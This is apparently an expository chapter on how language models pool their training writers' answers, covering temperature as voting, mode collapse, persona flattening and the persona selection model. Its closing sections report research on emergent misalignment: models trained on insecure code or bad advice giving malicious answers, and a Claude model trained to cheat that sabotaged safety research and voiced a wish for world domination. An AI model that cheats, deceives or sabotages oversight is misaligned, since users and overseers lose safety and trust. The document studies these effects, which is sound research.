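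If five people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each voter is wrong more often than right, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. When each of the five is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

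Real people's mistakes are rarely independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never talk to each other can still go wrong together because they saw the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the rest, and each voter is right two thirds of the time when it is sound and one third of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall, but the majority vote of a very large group is right only about 80% of the time, because it almost always gets the misleading cases wrong.

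A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. If an expert is right 90% of the time and two other voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time. The two weaker voters overrule the expert's right answers more often than they correct the expert's mistakes.

Many questions have more than two possible answers, which can make it easier for the right answer to win a vote. It can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer.

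### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature makes sampling from a mixture of writers resemble a vote among them. If p(x) is the model's probability for option x and T is the temperature, the software picks x with probability

q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

where the sum over every option y makes the new probabilities add up to one. An option that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes four times as likely at temperature 0.5 and 1,024 times as likely at 0.1.

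Suppose 40 out of 100 writers would give the right answer to a question, and the other 60 are split evenly among three wrong answers. A perfect mixture of these writers answers as follows:

| Temperature | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1 the model is as reliable as a writer picked at random. At temperature 0 it gives the answer with the most votes, which can be right even when most writers would have been wrong. Each vote is weighted by the writer's weight in the mixture, and a writer who is unsure splits their vote.

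However, the vote is on the next token, not on the whole answer. Suppose 40% of the writers would name Los Angeles as the largest city in California, 30% San Francisco and 30% San Diego. Los Angeles is the most common answer, but 60% of the writers start with "San". At temperature 0 the model therefore starts with "San" and can no longer get the answer right. At temperature 0.25 it says Los Angeles only about 16% of the time. Applying the same temperature to the three complete answers would raise that to 61%.

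Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are equivalent. They designed a way to favour likely texts as a whole:

1. The software generates a stretch of text and picks a random position in it.
2. The model rewrites everything after that position.
3. The software keeps either the old or the new version, with a preference for the likelier one, and repeats the process many times.

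With this method, base models came close to versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and sometimes did better on programming problems.

Power sampling can't supply knowledge that the base model lacks. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that it helps only if the base model is already reasonably good at the task. With one Qwen base model, a version of the method scored 70.6% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 63.1% for sampling at low temperature. It had no clear advantage on a set of hard science questions.

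### Beating the best writer

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) work out when a model can outperform everyone whose text it learned from. They assume that every writer is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly.

Under these assumptions, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best writer. Its answers are a random draw from the writers' answers, so its average score is the average of their scores. If three writers score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%.

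A low temperature can change this, as Zhang and colleagues prove in two simple cases. In one, a single writer knows every answer but is careless. Suppose the writer picks one of four options at random 40% of the time. They are right 70% of the time and give each wrong answer 10% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always gives the most common answer, which is the right one. So a model can outperform its source without a crowd, by pooling one person's answers over many occasions.

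The other case involves specialists. Suppose one writer knows all of history and guesses at geography, and another does the reverse. With four options per question and equal numbers of questions on both subjects, each writer scores 62.5%. On every question, the right answer gets 1.25 votes and each wrong answer gets 0.25, so at temperature 0 the model scores 100%.

In both cases, writers who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options. If they shared a wrong belief instead, the wrong answer could win the vote. The general result is only that sampling at any low enough temperature beats the best writer exactly when always giving the most likely answer does. Whether always giving the most likely answer beats the best of a group of real writers is an empirical question.

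### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings measure players' skill. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500. The models received each game as a written list of moves, without a picture of the board or an explanation of the rules. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

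At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. On common rating scales, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the points. Neither of these models beat its training limit at temperature 1, and the third model didn't beat its limit at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes most of the blunders. The resulting play still isn't excellent. At the low temperature, the model trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

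Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training data weren't varied enough. In positions that occurred often, players' moves became more alike as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like someone rated 1500 who makes many random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like someone rated 2000 who makes many random mistakes. The stronger players' remaining mistakes presumably come more often from things none of them understand, which voting can't fix. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing only three groups, which differ in skill as well as variety.

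After about move 15, most positions in a game have never occurred before, so the model could not have chosen its moves there by taking a vote among players in the data. It had to use similar positions to estimate what such players would do. Its success shows that pooling can work on new cases, at least if they resemble the old ones.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish a vote from two other ways a model can outperform its sources, which they call skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three with facts about fictional people and places, so that the models couldn't have learned the answers elsewhere. Simulated writers, each with some true and some false beliefs, produced the training text.

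In the voting experiment, each writer's errors were random. Even when each writer knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 writers answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the individual writers' accuracy.

Skill selection works because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each averages 60% across both fields. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the text about cryptography, a mixture of the two is right 78% of the time in each field (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). The mixture therefore beats both writers' overall scores, even at temperature 1. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed that both writers were equally likely to answer every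 question.

For a mixture of two writers a and b to beat both of them in this way, Abreu and colleagues prove that the following must hold on average over the questions:

(score of a − score of b) × (weight of a − weight of b) > 0

For the mixture to beat the best writer, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to be more likely to have written about it. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote mostly about the other's field, the mixture would be right only 42% of the time. In the experiments, even when writers knew as little as 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough writers and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

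Skill generalization produces answers that no single writer could have given. One writer might know which town a woman was born in, while another knows who founded that town. Neither can name the founder of the woman's birthplace, but a model that learned from both might. A version of Llama with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers were common. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote down the intermediate step first, which split each problem into questions that some writer could have answered.

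### When writers share a mistake

In practice, writers often make the same mistakes. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when errors aren't independent. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one set of training texts, while in another every incorrect solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

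At temperature 0, the largest models in this test solved 53% of new problems after training on random errors and 36% after training on the shared false rule. Part of the difference arises because random errors divide their probability among many wrong solutions. To separate this effect from a real preference for correct solutions, Krestnikov added up the probability of every possible wrong solution. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability. The largest models gave it 59% after training on random errors and 49% after training on the false rule.

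Training slightly favoured the correct solution when the errors were unpredictable, but not when they followed this kind of false rule. (A different false rule, which changed only one step, did lose some probability.) When the false rule was four times as common as the correct one, the models favoured it in 90% of comparisons. A widespread misconception is much more like a shared false rule than a random slip, so lowering the temperature would make a model repeat it more reliably.

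The context can also give the most votes to people who don't know the answer. Suppose again that the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote mostly about each other's field, and that everyone who gets a certain question wrong gives the same wrong answer. That answer then has a probability of 58%, so the model is right 42% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Mistakes already in a conversation, like those that Sinha and colleagues planted, may have a similar effect, and lowering the temperature wouldn't remove them.

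This applies only when one answer is correct regardless of how people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that questions of taste may have no such answer, and that philosophers dispute whether moral questions do. A low temperature also selects the most common view on these questions, but that view's popularity is not evidence that it is correct.

### Simulated people who know too much

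A model that gives the best available answer is a poor imitation of someone who doesn't know it. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) called this the "hyper-accuracy distortion" in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They had models answer general-knowledge questions as 1,500 people with different names and titles. They specified in the context that the person couldn't look anything up and should guess if unsure. For some questions, they could compare the results with the answers of 52 real people.

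The table gives the median answer and, in brackets, the width of the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Davinci was a base model from the GPT-3 family.

| Question | Correct answer | Real people | Davinci | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
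| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

Most of GPT-4's simulated people gave the same answer, and it was right or nearly right. When Aher's group asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the Moon, the girl in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and worked out that the drive would take 166 days.

A vote among ordinary people can't explain these answers. The real people's median for Mars was the length of a year on Earth, and their median for the melting point of aluminium was wrong by 420 degrees. Skill selection is a better explanation, because someone who writes down that melting point has usually looked it up. But a good mixture of writers should produce wrong guesses when the context describes someone guessing. Davinci produced such guesses, and they varied more than real people's on three of the four questions.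 Aher and colleagues therefore suspected that post-training caused the distortion, although they couldn't rule out other differences between the models, whose details OpenAI hadn't published.

Newer models still answer too accurately when told to imitate a typical person. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils in the comparison group got 69% of the questions right, while the models got 96–99%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did. Within the same model family, the more capable model imitated the pupils less realistically.

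Balog and Bakken came closer to the pupils' results by having the model first extract a limited number of statements from the text and then answer from those statements alone. This suggests that telling a model to play a child doesn't stop it from using what it can work out, and that withholding information works better. But the tests used only post-trained models, so they don't show whether current base models have the same problem.

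Simulated students also sound too competent. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that when models continued students' spoken reasoning about a problem, their continuations were more coherent and more focused on the solution than real students' speech. The paper suggests this may be because the training text is full of polished solutions by experts. If so, the problem is partly that the training text contains too few confused first attempts, which people rarely publish.

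### Proofs that nobody had written

Voting among writers could not explain some results from 2026. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to settle for more than half a century, as Howlett (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. In October, OpenAI published hundreds more results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, these results covered 372 open problems and included full solutions to 63% of them.

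No writer had found these proofs, so a model could not have produced them by choosing the answer most writers gave. Zhang and colleagues had said that removing errors was no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond human experts. Combining different writers' knowledge probably contributed, and so did reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts whether or not anyone has made them before. Pooling may still help with the individual steps. If a proof has 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole proof is right only 37% of the time, but if each step is right 99.9% of the time, the whole proof is right 90% of the time.

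## When pooling flattens or exaggerates

Lowering the temperature removes many mistakes because they are rarer than the right answer. It removes minority opinions for the same reason. The calculation uses only each answer's probability, so it suppresses an unpopular view as much as an equally improbable mistake.

Suppose 60% of writers support a ban on cars in city centres and 40% oppose it. The table shows how a perfect mixture of these writers would answer. The last column covers ten questions that each divide writers 60 to 40. It assumes that a writer's view on one question is unrelated to their views on the others.

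| Temperature | Supports the ban | Opposes it | Gives the majority answer to all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 29% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only about one person in 165 holds the majority view on all ten questions, and most people disagree with the majority on several of them. At temperature 0, the model always answers like that unusual person. As the temperature drops, the views of smaller minorities disappear sooner. A view held by 10% of writers appears in 1.2% of answers at temperature 0.5.

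### Four effects with different causes

**Loss of variety** means a model's answers vary less than people's. If 20% of viewers give a film two stars, 60% give it three and 20% give it four, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of three-star ratings to 82%. The average rating stays the same.

A **shift of the average** means the typical answer changes. When support for the car ban rises from 60% to 88%, the average shifts and variety also falls. The average can also shift alone, for example if every simulated viewer gives one more star than the real viewer would.

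**Caricature** makes a group seem more distinctive than it is. Suppose 60% of city dwellers and 40% of villagers support the ban, a gap of 20 points. At temperature 0.2 the figures become 88% and 12%, so the gap almost quadruples. A model can also give a group traits that outsiders attribute to it.

**Amplification beyond any writer** occurs when the model has a stronger tendency than anyone it learned from. Suppose every writer would support the ban on 60% of occasions. At temperature 0.2, the model supports it 88% of the time, more often than any writer. If instead 60 writers always support the ban and 40 never do, the model still supports it 88% of the time, but this is less often than the 60 supporters do.

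| Effect | Can a perfect mixture show it at temperature 1? | Can a low temperature cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | Not compared with the writers, though the writers may vary less than the public | Yes |
| Shift of the average | Only if the writers differ from the public | Yes, if opinion is lopsided |
| Caricature | Yes, if a group's name brings up text by outsiders | Yes |
| Amplification beyond any writer | No, because its probabilities are averages of the writers' | Yes |

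Post-training can cause all four, because it can raise or lower the probability of any answer.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to the people who rate models' answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar or easy to process, so raters may favour conventional answers without meaning to.

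To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, where both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability a base model gave to its tokens. For each standard deviation by which one answer was more typical than the other, the odds that raters found it more helpful rose by 42–47%, depending on the base model. Some of this may be a preference for real quality, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear text is probably easier to predict.

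A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Reinforcement learning from such ratings usually maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose the reward includes α times the logarithm of an answer's probability in the base model, and the penalty has strength β. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the best solution is then

p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^(1 + α/β)

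where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the same as sampling the base model at a temperature of 1 / (1 + α/β). If α equals β, that temperature is 0.5, and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. If α is four times β, it is 0.2, and the split becomes 88/12. The sharpening applies to whole answers, so it avoids the problem of favouring a common first word. The researchers' estimates of α can't simply be put into this formula, because they measured typicality per token and the formula uses the probability of the entire answer.

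*Verbalized Sampling* also compares the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with the Tulu 3 models, which were post-trained from it. The diversity score, which is 100% minus the average similarity between answers to the same request, was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after training on raters' preferences. This is good evidence that post-training reduces variety, but raters can't account for all of the decline, because some of it came earlier, when the developers trained the model on example answers without asking anyone to compare them.

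Training on examples doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this training can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the usual way of formatting a chat may also suppress variety.

Much of the lost variety seems to remain in the model. When Zhang and Yu's group asked the preference-trained Tulu model for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, its diversity score recovered to about 15%. They also asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. The models kept returning to a few when asked for one state at a time, but came much closer to an estimate of what pre-training had taught them when asked for states with probabilities. The second request asks a model to describe the range of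 answers rather than choose one, so the model can do it well even if the character it normally plays gives the same answer every time.

### Many models and one metaphor

If post-training favours typical answers, models from different companies may converge on the same ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked chatbots. Its main results cover 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. The researchers used software to score how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

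When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but any two texts about the same subject would score higher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of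 them scored above 0.8. In Jiang's study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This suggests some convergence, but less than the original comparison did.

The metaphors for time also need a human comparison. Jiang's group described the models' metaphors as two clusters, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer's group classified 2,150 of the original study's answers and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. The answers are more concentrated than the two-cluster description suggests, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. If nine in ten people would also choose a river, a model that perfectly reproduced the mixture of human writers would choose it just as often. Neither study has a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer's group tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that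 language models had written most of the submissions.

Agreement between different models is less surprising than it seems, because two perfect mixtures of the same writers would agree with each other just as often as each agrees with itself. Jiang's group leave open whether the cause is shared training text, post-training or text that one model generated and another learned from. Their sampling method also increased agreement a little, because at each step it discarded the least likely tokens, which together held up to a tenth of the probability.

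Changing the request also changes the answers. Schaeffer's group had 15 newer models write metaphors about twelve topics. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over ideas they already used.

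### What a group's name brings up

People who simulate surveys often tell a model to answer as a member of a group. The answers can be caricatures even at temperature 1, because text that names a group often comes from people outside it.

Suppose 2% of writers are blind and mention it in 2% of their texts, while the other 98% mention a blind person's views in 0.1% of theirs. Sighted writers then produce about 71% of the texts that mention blindness, because there are so many more of them. A mixture prompted with "a blind person's opinion on immigration" should therefore give most of its weight to sighted writers. It should give little weight to what blind people write about immigration, because they usually have no reason to mention their sight there.

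Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether chat models told to adopt an identity answer more like members of that group or like outsiders imitating it. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities. Some participants answered open questions for their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four chat models answered the same questions after being told which identity to adopt.

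One question asked what it is like to have a certain identity in American society. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this pattern held in more than half of the comparisons for people with impaired vision and for non-binary people, but in under a third for White people. The pattern didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, said they couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border.

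Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants had written. This supports the training-text explanation, since writers give their name much more often than their race. The cause here is probably the mixture itself, and raising the temperature wouldn't remove it.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on almost every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of people in the same group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five answer categories in a hundred attempts. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, but its opinions still varied less than people's.

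They blame pre-training for this, arguing that it rewards a model for producing the more likely text. But pre-training rewards accurate probabilities, and the further training that all four models in the study had been through is a more likely cause of most of the flattening. One of the models had learned from conversations without refusals or moral lectures, so training a model to be cautious can't be the whole explanation.

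Post-training can also widen the differences between groups. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven post-trained models with their base models. They changed one feature of a described person at a time, such as attitude to risk, and measured how much this moved the model's log odds between two answers. Post-training multiplied the average effect by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model. The largest increase is about the same as that from sampling at temperature 0.2, which multiplies all log odds by five and would turn the city dwellers' 60% and the villagers' 40% into 88% and 12%.

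Training did not change every effect equally. In OLMo-3, training on example answers strengthened effects in 157 of 171 combinations of feature and task, but differences between genders shrank in all three kinds of task. When Zhou's group compared models with human surveys, the version that responded more strongly to the description sometimes matched people less well. Adjusting the temperature largely removed this disadvantage, so much of it came from overconfident answers. The adjustment didn't correct cases where the model ranked the groups in the wrong order.

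### Simulated people who are too alike and too different

A more detailed description might avoid these problems because it picks out an individual instead of a group. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 descriptions of fictional people, each with 26 features, including age, politics, hobbies and personality. Eight post-trained models played every person in three tasks: a 44-question personality test, 131 moral scenarios and a set of self-introductions. The researchers also had answers to the personality test from 2,058 Americans.

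The researchers call their main result "persona collapse", meaning that different character descriptions lead to similar behaviour. For each American, they checked whether any of a model's characters had given similar answers. The share of Americans with a match ranged from 6% to 80%, depending on the model, and adding more characters barely raised it. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained to play literary characters, chose the middle option for 84% of its answers. Its characters matched 16% of the Americans, compared with 47% for the chat model it was based on.

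The same test also showed exaggeration. Each description gave a character a low, neutral or high level of certain traits. In most of the models, the average scores of characters with high and low levels differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations.

That comparison is too harsh, because ordinary groups such as men and women aren't selected for having extreme personalities. Sorting real people into thirds by their own scores would put the top and bottom thirds about 4.1 apart on this measure, if the scores followed a bell curve. Compared with that gap, most of the models still exaggerated the difference, but by a factor of two or three rather than fifteen or more.

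In the moral scenarios, the models did nearly the opposite, and a character's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. One model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same answer for all 1,144 characters in 17 of the 131 scenarios. This task had no human sample, but politics presumably explains more of the variation in people's answers. A model may exaggerate a trait that the description states outright but underuse one whose relevance it has to infer.

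These results can't show whether post-training caused the collapse, because none of the eight models was a base model. Xiao's group left base models out because they don't reliably follow instructions to play a character. Further training for role-play narrowed the range of characters in both cases they tested. Some of the exaggeration may start before post-training, since Kang and colleagues found that one trait predicts the others too well even in people simulated by base models.

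### Moral biases stronger than people's

People often judge a harmful action more severely than a failure to act with the same result, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models share it. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others the best overall outcome against a moral rule.

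On average, the models were more altruistic than the participants. They also showed a stronger omission bias and usually recommended doing nothing. A second study with 490 people found the same omission bias, and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias people didn't have. These models' advice could therefore change with the wording of the question even when the action stayed the same. For example, a model might answer "no" to both "Should she report her colleague?" and "Should she stay silent?"

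These biases probably have different causes. Omission bias is common among people, so lowering the temperature or training on raters' preferences could turn a modest human tendency into a strong one. People don't share the preference for "no", so pooling their judgements can't produce it. It may come from what usually follows a yes-or-no question in the training text, or from post-training that rewards caution. The extra altruism may also come from post-training, since developers want an assistant to give considerate advice.

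Cheung and colleagues compared models with the average participant, so their results don't show that the models are more biased than every individual writer. Some participants may have preferred inaction as consistently as the models did. To find out, researchers would have to give each person many dilemmas and compare the models with the most biased individuals.

Takemoto's *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found a similar pattern earlier, using the Moral Machine dilemmas. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly matched people's preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets, but tended to be more uncompromising. We would expect this if something had exaggerated a human majority view.

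Such results are less certain because a model's answers can depend on how the questions are formatted. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about these judgements don't hold up.

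## How further training picks one character

A preference for typical answers can make a model's replies more alike, but it doesn't determine whose replies they resemble. A base model can continue a text as a nurse, a comedian or a troll. After post-training, the same network answers nearly everyone as one polite assistant. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, post-training has this effect because it acts as evidence about who the assistant is.

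### Training examples as evidence

The persona selection model has four steps:

1. Pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over characters. When the context is a dialogue with an assistant, the distribution amounts to a set of guesses about that assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each post-training example pairs a request with a reply. Characters who would probably have given that reply gain weight, and the others lose it.
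3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the assistant appears in a conversation.
4. To predict what the finished system will do, one asks what the assistant would do, given the traits the model has come to attribute to that character.

This resembles the way a mixture's weights change with the context, except that training alters the network itself, so the change outlasts the conversation.

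Suppose a base model gives a 90% probability to a careful programmer answering coding questions, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a saboteur. Asked for ordinary code, these three leave a security hole 1%, 20% and 80% of the time. If training followed Bayes' rule exactly, examples of insecure code would change the weights as follows:

| Insecure examples | Careful programmer | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
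|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| one | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| two | 0.9% | 36% | 63% |
| three | 0.02% | 12% | 88% |

A saboteur is also more likely to give dangerous medical advice, so the model's answers about medicine would get worse even though no example mentioned medicine. But if every request had explicitly asked for insecure code, all three programmers would have supplied it and the weights would barely have changed. Consistent with this, Marks and colleagues report that real models trained on the same insecure code don't become broadly hostile if the requests ask for it. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

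Real training makes many small changes to a network's internal numbers, and nothing guarantees that they add up to Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all further training as an update of this kind. They don't claim that the assistant is a single character who is consistent everywhere. For instance, if someone fills the context with examples of the assistant obeying harmful requests, those examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant obeys such requests. They also accept that further training can teach skills that no writer in the training text had, such as the syntax for operating software tools.

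Some of the evidence for this account comes from odd side effects of training. Marks and colleagues describe a language model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. This is good evidence that training changes what a model infers about a text's origin. It is weaker evidence about character, because inferring that the text is old would explain the result without any particular personality.

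### From insecure code to hostility

The best-known side effect seems to involve personality. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance made it stronger. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

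The effect also appears when the model has no bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They gave it no examples of bad advice and scored its own advice higher when it was wrong. It too became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on a different character, such as a "bad boy". A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model probably drew on a character it could already represent.

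The researchers looked for that character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared the model before and after the harmful training, picked out features that had become more active, and directly strengthened or weakened them. The most influential feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the retrained models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

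The hostility was also easy to undo. Thirty-five training steps on secure code almost eliminated it, and the same number on correct health advice reduced malicious answers to 0.5%. That would make sense if the helpful character had become less likely without disappearing. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The hostility and the habit of writing insecure code can therefore change separately, which we wouldn't expect if training only shifted the model between a careful programmer and a saboteur.

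The link to human writers is less direct than the term "toxic persona" suggests. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. They then searched a million web documents for ones that activated such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models hostile, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

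One explanation is that a villainous answer to a user's question reveals much more about the assistant than a story about a villain does. This would fit the persona selection model. However, Vetter and colleagues can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from the effect of phrasing written by other language models, so the phrasing may matter too.

Cheating in training also has inconsistent effects. Marks and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. In the experiments by Wang's group, cheating on real coding problems increased deception but produced no misaligned answers on their main test. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another case where cheating did not lead to blatant misalignment. The persona selection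 model is compatible with both outcomes, because cheating may be stronger evidence of malice in some settings than in others. To test it properly, researchers would have to say in advance what each kind of example implies about the character.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment from harmful training is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question from its internal activity on that question before the training.

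### Where the assistant comes from

If post-training selects a character, something like that character should already exist in the base model. *The Assistant Axis* tests this with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to ones such as consultants and evaluators, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the difference between the model's average activity as the assistant and its average in the other roles.

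The researchers took this axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. When the base models continued "My job is to", steering them towards the assistant end of the axis produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious purpose. So the axis already represented helpful people before post-training, and its association with being an AI seems to have come later.

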